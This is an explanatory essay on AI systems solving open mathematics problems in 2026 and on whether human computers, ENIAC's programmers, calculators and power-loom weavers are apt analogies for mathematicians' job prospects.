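# Calculators, automobiles and mental calculators as historical analogies for AI and mathematicians' jobs

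## Why mathematicians are looking for precedents

In 2026 AI systems began to solve famous open problems in mathematics, and mathematicians had to ask what would become of their jobs. Many of the answers were comparisons with earlier machines. Electronic computers replaced people who calculated by hand. Pocket calculators took over arithmetic in offices and schools, cars replaced horses, and employers lost interest in people who could multiply large numbers in their heads. These comparisons imply contradictory forecasts for mathematicians.

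### What mathematicians do for a living

Most research mathematicians work at universities, which pay them to teach and do research. Their research centres on proof, a chain of logical steps from what mathematicians already know to a new statement, called a theorem. A conjecture is a statement that looks true but has no proof yet. Mathematicians also decide which questions deserve work, build theories, check one another's papers before publication, give talks and supervise doctoral students. The *Open Letter about the Mathathon* (2026), which objects to a Caltech contest in which entrants prompt AI models to solve research problems, says that mathematicians also take care not to scoop a colleague who has almost finished a proof.

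In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Terence Tao (2026) lists several goals of mathematics, including solving problems, developing theories, understanding the world, sustaining a community and training its next generation. He knows of no official list. In the past, progress on one goal came with progress on the others. Someone who solved a hard problem often had to invent a technique, which other mathematicians learned and taught to students, and which later appeared in textbooks. A hiring committee could look at the proof and mostly assume the other benefits would follow.

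Hard proofs were also rare, and Tao argues that journals, prizes, promotion criteria and the rules about who was first all assume that rarity. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026), a draft plan for the Netherlands, says the same of PhD programmes. Proving theorems is only part of a mathematician's job, but it has had a disproportionate influence on who gets hired. Refereeing, which Tao considers essential, is voluntary and brings little credit. Just before the Congress of mathematicians in July 2026, AI settled several long-standing questions. According to *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse* (Howlett, 2026), any one of those results would, a few months earlier, have won a young mathematician a prominent publication and a tenure-track job, which can become permanent.

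### What AI had done by December 2026

In mid-2025, AI's most prominent achievement in mathematics was a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. Within a year, AI systems were solving research problems. Because companies announce successes and keep quiet about failures, Tao singles out an independent test called First Proof. Working mathematicians contributed ten research problems whose solutions they knew but had never posted online. Four AI systems attempted them using models publicly available in late May 2026, and expert referees passed at least one solution to each of seven problems. The computing cost tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

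On September 8 OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents, programs that pursue a goal with little supervision, had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem. They found a singularity, a point at which the standard equations for fluid flow break down. The problem is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the proof had passed formal verification in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. The model took 88 hours, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026).

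On October 6 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had given a model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer reviewed the release four days later in *On mass-produced math* (2026). OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases; 42% came with a complete Lean certificate. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. They estimate, very roughly, that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing. That cost matters about as much as the model's ability in a comparison with earlier machines, because employers seldom replace people with something more expensive.

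A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on November 20. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's Claude models in 17.4 million lines of Lean. At a dinner the night before, someone asked whether such a proof was still several years off. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was there, recalls in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that he answered that one should no longer be sure of such things.

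In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026), a writer on the forum LessWrong, concluded in early December that the leading AI systems had become superhuman at solving open mathematical problems. djbinder recalls that only a few years earlier people were mocking such systems because they could not reliably multiply numbers.

### The Congress, and September

The International Congress of Mathematicians, held every four years, met in Philadelphia in July 2026. At a press conference there, Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, perhaps the most prestigious prize in mathematics, announced a move to OpenAI's safety team. Tsimerman expected that "very shortly AI will become robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians currently do". Yu Deng, another new medallist, said at the same press conference that AI would help mathematicians instead of replacing them, with people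 supplying the ideas and machines the technical details. For Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, a reporter spoke to more than 20 mathematicians in Philadelphia and was surprised at how many felt optimistic about their own work, at least for the near future. Most of those who used AI used it to search the literature or to fill in pieces of a larger project. Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University thought that people early in their careers were generally more anxious. In a lecture on July 24, Tao spoke of "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices".

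In early August about 40 people, many of them leading mathematicians, met at OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto gave a talk called "The End of Mathematics", which described a world in which AI produces so much advanced research that there is little reason to keep human experts, and "human expertise in mathematics is totally lost". Litt thought this unlikely but wanted mathematicians to act. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, a co-organiser, described milder futures to The Washington Post (*This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken*). Mathematics might come to resemble software engineering, with hundreds of people working on a common problem, or museum curation, with humans choosing among AI's discoveries.

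The September announcement hardened opinion. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that human mathematicians were "forevermore dethroned as the main theorem-proving entities on planet earth". Two days after the news, Ken Ono, who had left academia for the start-up Axiom Math, told some 150 students, postdocs and professors at Berkeley that the students might be graduating into "a profession that might not even exist". The audience was angry, and Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) reports that people asked question after question on every slide. On September 11, twenty-five Fields medalists published a declaration against the "mass production" of AI proofs, which they believe endangers the subject's human culture. Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, noted that Tao signed it only months after appearing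 in a promotional video for OpenAI.

Tao also worried, more specifically, that fruitful open problems are running low. People can invent open problems without end, but most of them teach nothing. On the day of the announcement, Tao (2026) compared this to a country that runs short of drinking water while surrounded by ocean.

Not everyone grieved, and some people grieved only some of the time. After the October release, Roman Sauer recognised one of his own favourite tricks in OpenAI's solutions to two unrelated problems, and called the solutions "deeply creative" in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Shanmu Jin, a medical resident in China, had used ChatGPT to solve a conjecture that professionals had failed to solve for decades, which is good news for people outside the profession who like mathematics. Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won a Fields Medal in 2022, cried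 on the night of the release and said, "They have annihilated my field of research." Steven Strogatz of Cornell University felt exhilarated on some days and discombobulated on others. *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep* (Thompson, 2026) records a taunt, "This has happened to other people before," that Strogatz said mathematicians were hearing from outsiders.

### The comparisons

That taunt is a historical claim, and it could be based on several different histories. The closest in subject matter is the history of human computers, people whom employers paid to calculate by written methods, usually in teams, until electronic machines did the same work. Pocket calculators and spreadsheets are the hopeful precedent, in which a machine removes the tedious part of a job and people get on with the rest. Mental calculators, people with an exceptional ability to calculate in their heads, raise the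 possibility that a skill can lose its market and survive as a performance. Chess is a related case. Howlett (2026), in *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, reports that one mathematician likened September 8 to the defeat of Garry Kasparov by IBM's Deep Blue computer in 1997.

The automobile supplies two more comparisons. In one, mathematicians are the horses, or the drivers and carriage makers whose living depended on horses. In the other, they are more like the residents of a city rebuilt around the car, and the worry is what a faster method does to shared institutions such as journals and seminars. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* quotes a researcher named Saha, who compared academics who stay sceptical of AI with John Henry, the folk hero who worked himself to death competing against a steam drill.

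### How an argument by analogy works

An argument by analogy takes the known outcome of one case and projects it onto a case still in progress. Philosophers call the known case the source and the new one the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out the standard form of the argument. Its premises are that the source resembles the target in certain respects and that the source has some further feature. From these it concludes that the target has that feature too, or something like it. For example, human computers can serve as the source, research mathematicians as the target, and the loss of the occupation as the further feature.

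Many resemblances alone do not make such an argument strong. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", among swans, follows the same logical rules as "is congruent with", among line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but it doesn't follow that congruent line segments do. Similarly, human computers and mathematicians both worked with numbers and pencils, but that alone does not show whether mathematicians will share the human computers' fate.

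An argument by analogy depends on a relation within the source case that connects the shared features to the outcome. Mary Hesse, who wrote on analogies in science in the 1960s, required this relation to be causal. Paul Bartha later allowed other kinds of connection, but he requires the arguer to spell out the connection and then asks whether it could also hold in the target case. A difference between the cases, however large, defeats the argument only if it breaks that connection.

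The game of Go is perhaps the closest analogue to 2026, according to djbinder, who also shows where the comparison fails. Professionals kept playing after the AI program AlphaGo surpassed the best human players, because Go is a contest between people, and a stronger machine does not stop two people from competing. Mathematicians lack this protection because mathematics is cumulative. Once a person or a machine has proved a theorem, it stays proved, and no mathematician can later win credit for being first.

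Alarming comparisons need the same treatment. Suppose that employers let human computers go because they wanted numbers and machines supplied them more cheaply. To predict the end of research mathematics from this, one has to show that universities want proofs in the same way. If universities mainly want teachers, or people who understand the subject, the comparison is weaker. Who decides may also differ, since mathematicians have some say in what happens to them, unlike the horses that automobiles replaced. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, objects that the question "What will happen to mathematics?" turns mathematicians into spectators, and urges them to ask what they want to happen. In October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard, and Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) contains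 advice on hiring that departments could act on at once. How much this matters depends on whether the departments' funders agree.

An analogy can also show either that an outcome is likely or only that it deserves serious attention. A single occupation from the past can seldom show more than the second. Several cases that supported the same conclusion would make a stronger argument, but the cases people cite about mathematics support different ones, so much depends on which causal relation holds in mathematics now.

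### Tasks, occupations and fields

Part of the disagreement comes from people using "mathematics" to mean a task, an occupation or a field. A task is one piece of work within a job, such as multiplying two numbers, proving a lemma (a small theorem used to prove a larger one) or teaching a class. An occupation is a kind of paid job with its own name and workforce, made up of many tasks. A field is a body of knowledge and practice, such as applied mathematics, and it can grow while an occupation within it disappears.

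A single task often contains several smaller ones. Tao divides problem solving alone into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, writing it up clearly, getting other mathematicians to digest and accept it, and working it into the standard theory that students learn. AI has made the most progress on the first two. On the third, Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard found in August that the best models explained the easy parts of an argument too much and the hard parts too little.

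Some of the statements from the summer and autumn are compatible once we distinguish between a task, an occupation and the field. Aaronson's "dethroned" is about a task, Ono was talking about an occupation, and Litt's worst case is about the field, or at least the human share in it. One can accept Aaronson's claim and reject the other two. Litt has imagined a library that holds a proof of every theorem, along with excellent guides to explain them, and he expects that mathematicians who walked in would start asking questions at once. The task of finding proofs would be gone, but the field would be doing well. The example doesn't settle the question about jobs, which is whether anyone would pay those mathematicians.

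When a machine arrives, several things can happen to an occupation. It can disappear, as employers stop hiring for it and the job title drops out of use. It can survive with different tasks, as would happen if universities kept their mathematicians but had them use the hours they now spend on proofs for explaining and refereeing. The number of workers or their pay can rise or fall while the daily work stays recognisable. Or people can keep practising the skill for pleasure or sport when no employer will pay for it.

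These outcomes can overlap, and none of them determines what happens to a particular worker. Economists call it displacement when people lose paid work because a machine has taken over their tasks. Displacement is easiest to see when a whole occupation disappears, but it can also happen in a growing occupation if the new jobs go to people other than those who lost the old ones.

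## Human computers: an occupation that ended while its field grew

Until about 1945, a computer was a person who did calculations. The Christian Science Monitor's *Before computers, there were these humans* reports that employers had been hiring them in teams for roughly two centuries, and that so many were women that one scientist measured calculations in "girl hours". The job no longer exists, but applied mathematics, the field the computers worked in, has grown a great deal since, so people cite this history both to alarm mathematicians and to comfort them.

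### How a team made a table

Scientists in the 19th and early 20th centuries looked up logarithms in books of tables, and people had to calculate every entry. In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony organised one of the largest such efforts at the Bureau du Cadastre, the land-survey office in Paris. A review in The New Atlantis calls the work there "factory-style", and de Prony divided it among three groups. Five or six mathematicians chose the formulas. Seven or eight people who knew mathematics well worked out starting values and instructions. Between 60 and 80 others filled in the tables, and most of them knew no arithmetic beyond addition and subtraction.

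Addition is enough because of a method called finite differences. Take the squares 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, 36. The gaps between them are 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, and the gaps between those are always 2. To extend the table without multiplying, add 2 to the last gap to get 13, then add 13 to 36 to get 49. The differences of any polynomial become constant if one takes them often enough, and over a short stretch a polynomial can come very close to a logarithm or a sine. A mathematician had to choose a polynomial for each stretch and a planner had to work out the first few differences, after which the remaining work was all addition.

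The Mathematical Tables Project, which began in New York in 1938, divided its work in a similar way. It gave the Works Progress Administration, a New Deal agency, the indoor jobs it wanted for the unemployed. According to *Mathematics for the Unemployed*, an article by the historian David Alan Grier for the Mathematical Association of America (MAA), the project had 450 computers and 12 mathematicians. Gertrude Blanch, who ran the mathematical side, had a doctorate from Cornell University and had been a bookkeeper at a hat shop.

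Blanch first needed a method for each table, so she sent assistants to the city's libraries to search the literature of astronomy, physics and electrical engineering, where useful methods were scattered. Her planning committee then turned each method into a step-by-step worksheet for the computers. NIST's *Prehistory*, a history by the US standards institute whose predecessor supported the project, describes the division of labor. Most of the computers only added. Fewer subtracted, fewer still multiplied by a single digit, and just one or two people divided. The computers did not understand negative numbers, so they wrote positive numbers in black pencil and negative ones in red. A sign on the wall said that black plus black makes black and red plus red makes red. Anyone who had to add a black number to a red one handed the sheet to Group 2.

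The last step was to check the table. Blanch soon found that having two people do the same calculation was not enough, because people who use the same technique tend to make the same mistakes. Instead, the computers took differences between successive entries in the finished table. If someone had written 17 in place of 16 in a table of squares, the second differences would run 2, 3, 0, 3 when they should all be 2, and the checker could see where to look for the error. The project produced 37 volumes in this way.

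A worksheet of this kind is very close to a computer program. Blanch and her committee wrote these programs for people to run, so the planners' skill carried over to electronic machines much more directly than the skill of the people who did the adding.

### Who did the work, and for what pay

Human computers worked on paper and followed a fixed procedure, so they didn't need the unusual gifts of mental calculators. The mathematics they needed ranged from very little to a lot.

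The Langley Memorial Aeronautical Laboratory in Virginia set up its first pool of five women in 1935. Langley belonged to the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), which became NASA in 1958. The pool was three years older than the New York project, although Grier's MAA article lists it among that project's descendants. Before 1935, Langley's engineers did their own calculations. *When Computers Were Women* (Light, 1999) quotes a government bulletin saying that young engineers elsewhere also did this work, as part of their training. The women at Langley read pressures off photographic film from the wind tunnels, ran the calculations and plotted the results. According to a 1942 document, they did more in a morning than an engineer alone could finish in a day.

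Langley had 75 women computers in 1942 and had trained about 400 by 1946, as McLennan and Gainer (2012) report in *When the Computer Wore a Skirt*. Most had at least a bachelor's degree. The civil service nonetheless classed them as "subprofessional" and paid them from $1,440 a year for a junior computer to $3,200 for a chief computer. Former computers recalled that men with similar qualifications were often hired as junior engineers, who started at $2,600.

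The pay was still good compared with the women's other options. Rowena Becker had earned $550 a year as a teacher in North Carolina. Dorothy Vaughan, a Black mathematics teacher in segregated Virginia who had worked summers as a laundress, started at $2,000, more than twice her teaching salary, according to Physics Today's *What it took to be a NASA computer* (2017). Langley put Vaughan and its other Black computers in a separate section, West Area Computing.

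The Army probably had the most demanding work. During the Second World War its Ballistic Research Laboratory recruited about 200 women to calculate firing tables, which tell gunners how to aim. Kathleen McNulty, hired in 1942 straight out of college, had never heard of numerical integration, the method she was to use, which breaks the flight of a shell into short steps. She calculated where the shell would be a tenth of a second after leaving the gun, used that result to calculate the next tenth, and carried on until the shell hit the ground. She remembered about fifteen multiplications and a square root in the equation. The shell wobbled as it slowed to the speed of sound, and she might then have to shorten the steps to a hundredth of a second. Every four lines she checked her figures against Simpson's rule, a standard formula.

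Calculating one trajectory took between twenty minutes and several days, depending on the equipment. A complete firing table took about a month, according to the National Women's History Museum's *Women and Computing*. The Army first looked for women with mathematics degrees. When it ran out, it took graduates in other subjects who knew some mathematics, and then high-school graduates. It classed McNulty as subprofessional too.

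Scientists did not think of such workers as colleagues. Grier's MAA article describes a member of the National Academy of Sciences who reasoned that mathematicians are successful, that the poor are not, and that the poor are therefore not scientists. He wanted the government to spend the New York project's budget on fellowships, and guessed that the money used to feed the families of 450 workers might support 30 mathematics students. Grier's *When Computers Were Human* tells the story of people who hoped to belong to the scientific community but lost their place, and the name "computer", to a machine.

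### From desk machines to electronic computers

Human computers used machines for years before machines ended the occupation. A desk calculator such as the Friden could multiply and take square roots. When Langley set up its pool, some people at NACA objected to the price of the calculators the women would need, but the laboratory bought them and kept hiring. The Army's computing office in Philadelphia, where McNulty worked, used desk calculators from the start and grew from about 16 people in 1942 to about 80 women and three men. Economists call a machine a complement to workers if it raises demand for them, and a substitute if it lowers demand. The war would have raised demand for calculation anyway, so one cannot say how far desk calculators were complements, but they clearly did not shrink these workforces.

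A desk calculator does one operation at a time, so somebody has to read the answer, write it down, decide from the worksheet what comes next and key it in. An electronic computer stores the intermediate results and runs through the whole sequence. It took over the steps between calculations, which had been the workers' job, as well as the arithmetic.

The Army paid for the first general-purpose machine of this kind, ENIAC, to speed up the calculation of its firing tables. Engineers at the University of Pennsylvania built it, and physicists first used it in late 1945. At its public demonstration in February 1946, it calculated a shell's path in less time than the shell would have taken to fly it. A newspaper reported that ENIAC had solved a problem in 15 seconds that would have taken a trained man several weeks. Light points out that this figure excluded the time women had spent setting up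 the problem.

Hand computing went on for years after the demonstration. In July 1946 the Army's laboratory hired a mathematics graduate, Homé McAllister, to calculate firing tables by hand. The New York project lost its relief funding in 1943 and shrank, but the Navy kept it going after the war, even as automatic machines began to overtake it. Langley acquired an early Bell computer in 1947 and formed a group of human computers under Sara Bullock to program it. Langley was still hiring people as computers in 1967, when it gave Christine Darden that title, though the work already included programming.

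The end is therefore hard to date. McLennan and Gainer trace Langley's human computers into the 1970s, and another NASA page traces them into the 1980s. Dudley Observatory's *What Happened to the Women Computers?* describes repeated encounters with people who remembered departments of women doing low-level mathematical work up to the 1970s. The Christian Science Monitor's reviewer writes that human computers disappeared "quickly" in the middle of the century. That fits the task better than the job title, which in some places lasted 25 years or more after ENIAC.

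Many of the early job losses also had nothing to do with electronic computers. The government dropped most of its wartime research projects after Japan surrendered. By 1946, most of the vacated computing posts at the National Bureau of Standards had gone to men returning from the war, and official publications were urging women to go home or to teach. In November 1945 the Army moved its group of human computers from Philadelphia to its proving ground in Aberdeen, Maryland. Lila Todd, a supervisor, recalled being one of the few who chose to go. ENIAC had not yet been shown to the public, and it did not reach Aberdeen until 1947.

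### Whether the same people became programmers

In the hopeful version of this history, the human computers moved up to better jobs. Dutykh (2026), in *Applied mathematics has met the machine before*, granted that the digital computer destroyed their jobs but wrote that "the same people took the higher jobs which it created", and called the change a promotion. *NASA's real 'Hidden Figures'*, a popular account, describes the women of West Computing becoming engineers and programmers. Runge (2026), in *On AI and Progress in Mathematics*, writes more cautiously that "some" of the women became programmers. How many of them moved up matters to mathematicians who use this history to judge their own prospects, so the records are worth checking.

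The best-documented group is the one around ENIAC. The Army chose six women from about 200 computers to program it, and accounts differ on how it picked them. Herman Goldstine, the Army's liaison officer, told Light that he had assigned six of the best. Todd remembered the Army asking each supervisor to name someone she could spare from urgent work, and ruling out the supervisors. Betty Jean Jennings remembered an open call, about a dozen applicants and an interview in which Goldstine asked whether she was afraid of electricity. Jennings was the second alternate, and got in because one of the chosen women did not want to give up a nice apartment and the first alternate was on vacation.

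In the 1990s Fritz, a former ENIAC programmer, collected the women's recollections in *The Women of ENIAC*. The table lists what the six did after working on ENIAC.

| ENIAC programmer | Later work |
|---|---|
| Betty Snyder (Holberton) | Designed logic and wrote software for the UNIVAC computer; stayed in computing until 1983 |
| Betty Jean Jennings (Bartik) | Led a programming group, then worked on two commercial machines; left in 1951 to raise a family; returned in 1967 as an editor |
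| Kathleen McNulty (Antonelli) | Moved to Aberdeen with ENIAC in 1947; left after a short time to marry |
| Frances Bilas (Spence) | Moved to Aberdeen; resigned in 1948 before the birth of her first child and did not return to full-time computing work |
| Ruth Lichterman (Teitelbaum) | Stayed about two years at Aberdeen; left to marry |
| Marlyn Wescoff (Meltzer) | Resigned in December 1946, before the move, to marry |

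Fritz names seven more women who programmed ENIAC at Aberdeen. One of them, Todd, stayed in computing until 1979. Another, Marie Bierstein, had a degree in French and Spanish; she left in 1954 and came back in the 1960s to program for a hospital. Counting the six, at least two of the thirteen women joined the laboratory only after the war. Fritz concludes that only Todd and Snyder had long computing careers without a major break, while three others returned after raising children. On this evidence, marriage was the main obstacle to the promotion. A married mathematician in 2026 does not face the same pressure to resign, so the short careers of the ENIAC women are a poor guide to how long a retrained mathematician's career would last.

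Even at the beginning, some of the new programming jobs went to newcomers. When Jennings set up her programming group in 1947, she planned to hire recent college graduates and train them, though she could have looked for experienced computers among the many the Army had let go. She later said that all but one of her recruits had outstanding careers in the field, and that she did not know what had become of the other.

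It is also debatable how much "higher" the new jobs were. The women had to learn ENIAC from its wiring diagrams, and became able to trace a fault almost to the individual vacuum tube. Yet according to *Women Were First Computer Programmers* (Ensmenger, 2012), managers gave the job to women because they expected it to be low-skill clerical work. The work took more skill than that, but for a while its pay and rank reflected the managers' expectation. Light writes that programming had become a man's job by the time it gained status. Stanford University's account of Ensmenger's research also describes women as the first programmers, and adds that the field stayed open to them for many years, with the shift to men under way by 1967.

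Guest (2025), in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, goes much further and classes the replacement of human computers by digital ones as harmful displacement, by which she means that people lost skill as well as work. Light's evidence suggests the opposite for the six women at ENIAC, who plainly ended up knowing more than before. Both could be right if a few people gained skill while everyone else lost it.

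### Langley, and the people missing from the record

The Langley evidence is more encouraging, though less exact. NACA abolished its segregated offices in 1958, and Vaughan and "many" of her group joined a new division for electronic computing, according to Shetterly, who wrote the book *Hidden Figures*. Vaughan became an expert in FORTRAN, an early programming language. The Computer History Museum's *Hidden Figures No Longer* describes how falling demand for hand computing had put her and her colleagues at risk of losing their jobs, so these workers avoided being replaced by a machine by learning to run it.

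It was probably a small one, since many West Computers had already left for other parts of the laboratory and nine remained in 1958, according to Shortform's summary of Shetterly's book. Vaughan, who had run West Computing for nearly a decade, kept a job and gained a skill, but she sought another management post after 1958 and never got one.

Katherine Johnson is the most famous of these women but fits the promotion story least well, because the electronic computer had little to do with her rise. She joined West Computing in 1953 and after a few weeks went on loan to the Flight Research Division, which never sent her back because its engineers found her too useful. She went on to calculate trajectories for the first American spaceflights, and in 1967 she co-authored a report on how astronauts could navigate by hand if automatic guidance failed.

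Exceptional computers had always been able to rise in this way. Smithsonian magazine's *Before Computers Were Machines, They Were Women* (2026) recounts that Sallie Pero, a computer at AT&T, became an engineer there in 1919 and later held a patent. To show that the machine led to promotions, one would need evidence that more computers moved up after it arrived than before. Most had not moved up before, and Smithsonian magazine's *“Hidden Figures” and Human Computers* (2018) describes promotion beyond computer as unlikely for a woman in 1942. I suspect the rate rose at Langley, where human computers took on programming as part of their existing jobs, but nobody seems to have counted the promotions.

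The records would make counting difficult. Beverly Golemba's study of the Langley women, a manuscript in the *Beverly E. Golemba papers*, is based on interviews with 13 named people, but the laboratory had trained about 400 by 1946. The Human Computer Project is still recovering the names of the rest. Few computers signed the reports they worked on. The War Department's press releases about ENIAC did not mention the women who programmed it, and Fritz could not name those who had wired it together.

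The surviving evidence also favors women who had long careers. A woman who spent thirty years at NASA leaves a personnel file and friends who remember her, so an interviewer can find her much more easily than one who left in 1946 and went back to teaching. Ruth Rauschenberger calculated bombing tables at Aberdeen until 1950, then left to raise a family without ever programming. She is in Fritz's article because he took the trouble to ask her. People like her may well have been the majority, and the surviving evidence supports Runge's "some".

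### What happened to the field

Applied mathematics, meanwhile, did very well. Electronic computers took over the work of human computers and also made it worth attempting problems that nobody would have given to a room full of people. In 1950 a team used ENIAC for the first numerical weather forecast, though people joked at the time that it took 25 hours to predict the next 24. In 1955 Fermi, Pasta, Ulam and Tsingou simulated a vibrating chain at Los Alamos and got a result that, according to Dutykh, started a branch of pure mathematics. Each such problem needed someone to choose a model, find a method the machine could carry out and judge whether to believe the answer.

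The planners of the hand-computing era already knew how to do much of this. John von Neumann, the Princeton mathematician who helped shape the modern computer, argued that the New York project's mathematical staff had skills that would be hard to replace. The standards bureau's applied mathematics and computing laboratories, which built two early electronic computers, grew out of that project. Blanch finished her career studying supersonic airflow for the Air Force.

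Some of the people she had trained did well too. Grier believes that the *Handbook of Mathematical Functions* has probably outsold every other mathematics book, and many of its authors had trained on the project's computing floor and in its lunchtime seminars. This is good evidence that a computing job could lead to mathematics, but Grier does not say how many of those authors had started among the 450 computers rather than the dozen mathematicians.

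Scientific American's *What the History of Math Can Teach Us* makes the strongest claim of growth. It says that jobs "multiplied", with programmers, mathematicians and computational physicists at NASA now far outnumbering the human computers it employed in the 1960s. The essay gives no figures. Even if it is right, it compares different people in different occupations, half a century apart. The comparison shows that NASA still needs mathematics, but a job created there in 2000 could not have supported a computer who lost hers in 1960.

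### Which of these people mathematicians resemble

Mathematics survived as a field after electronic computers ended the occupation of human computer. Anyone using this history to forecast what will happen to today's mathematicians needs to specify which people in the old computing office they correspond to.

The obvious comparison for mathematicians is Blanch, who had a doctorate in mathematics and whose kind of knowledge became more useful with electronic computers. By that comparison, AI would take over the routine parts of proof while mathematicians choose the problems and plan the proofs. But ENIAC could not plan, so it needed people to turn a problem into steps, and those people became the first programmers. In the proofs that OpenAI released in October 2026, the model both found the steps and carried them out, and another program checked many of the proofs. In de Prony's office, that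 would have mechanised most of the second group's work as well as the third's. People still decided which problems to ask about, but de Prony needed only five or six people at that level.

So a mathematician whose salary depends on proving theorems is at some risk of losing the job as the human computers did. But the computers were unusually vulnerable, because their employers had built the occupation around a single task. Langley took calculation away from its engineers, gave it to a separate pool of women and paid them only to calculate. Once machines could do the calculations, the women had little left to do unless they could find other work at Langley. Most research mathematicians also teach and supervise students, and universities would still need that work done if they no longer needed the proofs.

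In that respect, mathematicians are closer to Langley's engineers. The engineers did their own calculations until 1935, when women employed as computers took over the work. Machines later replaced the women, but the engineers kept their jobs because NACA had hired them to improve aircraft. The comparison holds for mathematicians only to the extent that universities employ them for something other than proving theorems, and hiring committees have so far given theorems a great deal of weight.

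## Calculators, spreadsheets and office work: why some occupations shrank and others grew

Langley's engineers kept their jobs after losing the task of calculating. People who expect the same for mathematicians often cite the pocket calculator. The World Economic Forum's *Calculators didn’t replace mathematicians, and AI won't replace humans* argues that the move from pencil and paper to calculators and then spreadsheets only made mathematicians "more valuable". The article comes from Globality, a company that sells AI software for choosing suppliers, and it gives no figures on mathematicians' jobs or pay.

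Calculators posed little threat to mathematicians because arithmetic is a tiny part of research in pure mathematics, so a machine that did all of it saved very little time. Occupations in which machines took over a large share of the work, such as weaving, bookkeeping and handling cash in banks, are better evidence of how AI might affect jobs. Some of these occupations grew afterwards and others shrank. Much of the difference depends on how much more people buy when the work gets cheaper, and on whether the machine takes over the easy tasks or the hard ones.

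### When cheaper work means more jobs

Suppose a workshop employs 100 people, and a machine takes over half of each person's hours at almost no cost. Each person can then produce twice as much. If competition forces the workshop to pass on the saving, the price halves. Whether the workshop then needs more people or fewer depends on how much more its customers buy at the lower price.

Economists measure the customers' response by the price elasticity of demand, e, which is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent. If each worker produces g times as much and the price falls in proportion, customers buy g^e times as much. Employment is therefore multiplied by g^e / g, or g^(e−1).

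With g = 2 and e = 0.5, customers buy about 1.41 times as much, and 71 workers can produce it, so the other 29 lose their jobs. With the same machine but e = 2, customers buy four times as much and the workshop needs 200 people.

At e = 1, employment stays the same. A customer with a fixed budget has this elasticity. For example, a charity with $1 million can dig 100 wells at $10,000 each or 200 wells at $5,000 each. If the price fell because each well now takes half the labour, the charity needs as many diggers as before.

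The economist James Bessen derives this relation in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2019). For people who worry about the speed of AI, he points out that faster improvement creates jobs faster when e is above 1 and people still do part of the work, but destroys them faster when e is below 1.

The formula assumes that wages are the only cost and that e stays constant as the price falls, which is seldom true for long. It also fails completely once no human task is left. If a machine takes over 99% of the hours, g is 100, and with e = 2 the formula predicts 100 times as many jobs. If the machine then takes over the last 1%, no jobs are left, however much customers buy.

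Occupations have rarely been completely automated. Bessen followed the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census up to 2010 and found only one, elevator operator, that disappeared largely because of automation. Telegraph operators also disappeared, but because customers stopped sending telegrams. Census categories are broad, so an occupation as narrow as human computer could vanish within one without being counted. In 2019, Bessen expected partial automation to remain the rule for another ten or twenty years because AI failed badly at many tasks that people do. That reason is now much weaker in mathematics.

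### Weavers

The power loom is the standard example of a machine that created jobs. *Toil and Technology* (Bessen, 2015) reports that in the 19th century, power looms removed 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of factory weavers rose. Techdirt's *Luddites Are Almost Always Wrong* quotes Bessen as saying that textile jobs quadrupled.

These numbers give a rough estimate of the elasticity. A 98% saving in labour means g is 50. For employment to quadruple, 50^(e−1) has to equal 4, so e must be about 1.35. Bessen's 2019 chapter gives separate figures for American cotton textiles, in which output per worker rose nearly thirtyfold over the century and consumption a hundredfold, which also implies an e of about 1.35. Both calculations exaggerate the effect of price, because growth in population and income also raised demand.

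Cheap cloth sold so well because most people had owned very little of it. Bessen's explanation is that people value some uses of cloth more than others. Someone will pay a high price for a first set of clothes, but will buy curtains only if cloth is cheap. When cloth is expensive, people can't afford many of these uses, and each fall in price lets them afford more. Once they have their clothes and curtains, a further fall in price hardly increases sales.

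Bessen's estimates of e, which he calls very rough, fall steeply in all three industries he studied.

| Industry | Early estimate of e | Late estimate of e |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

At an elasticity of 0.02, doubling output per worker cuts employment almost in half. American mills that wove cotton and synthetic fabrics had more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Imports account for some of that loss, especially after the mid-1990s, but Bessen attributes most of the decline in manufacturing jobs since the 1950s to technology and changing demand. Automation has therefore both added and eliminated jobs in the same industry, in different centuries.

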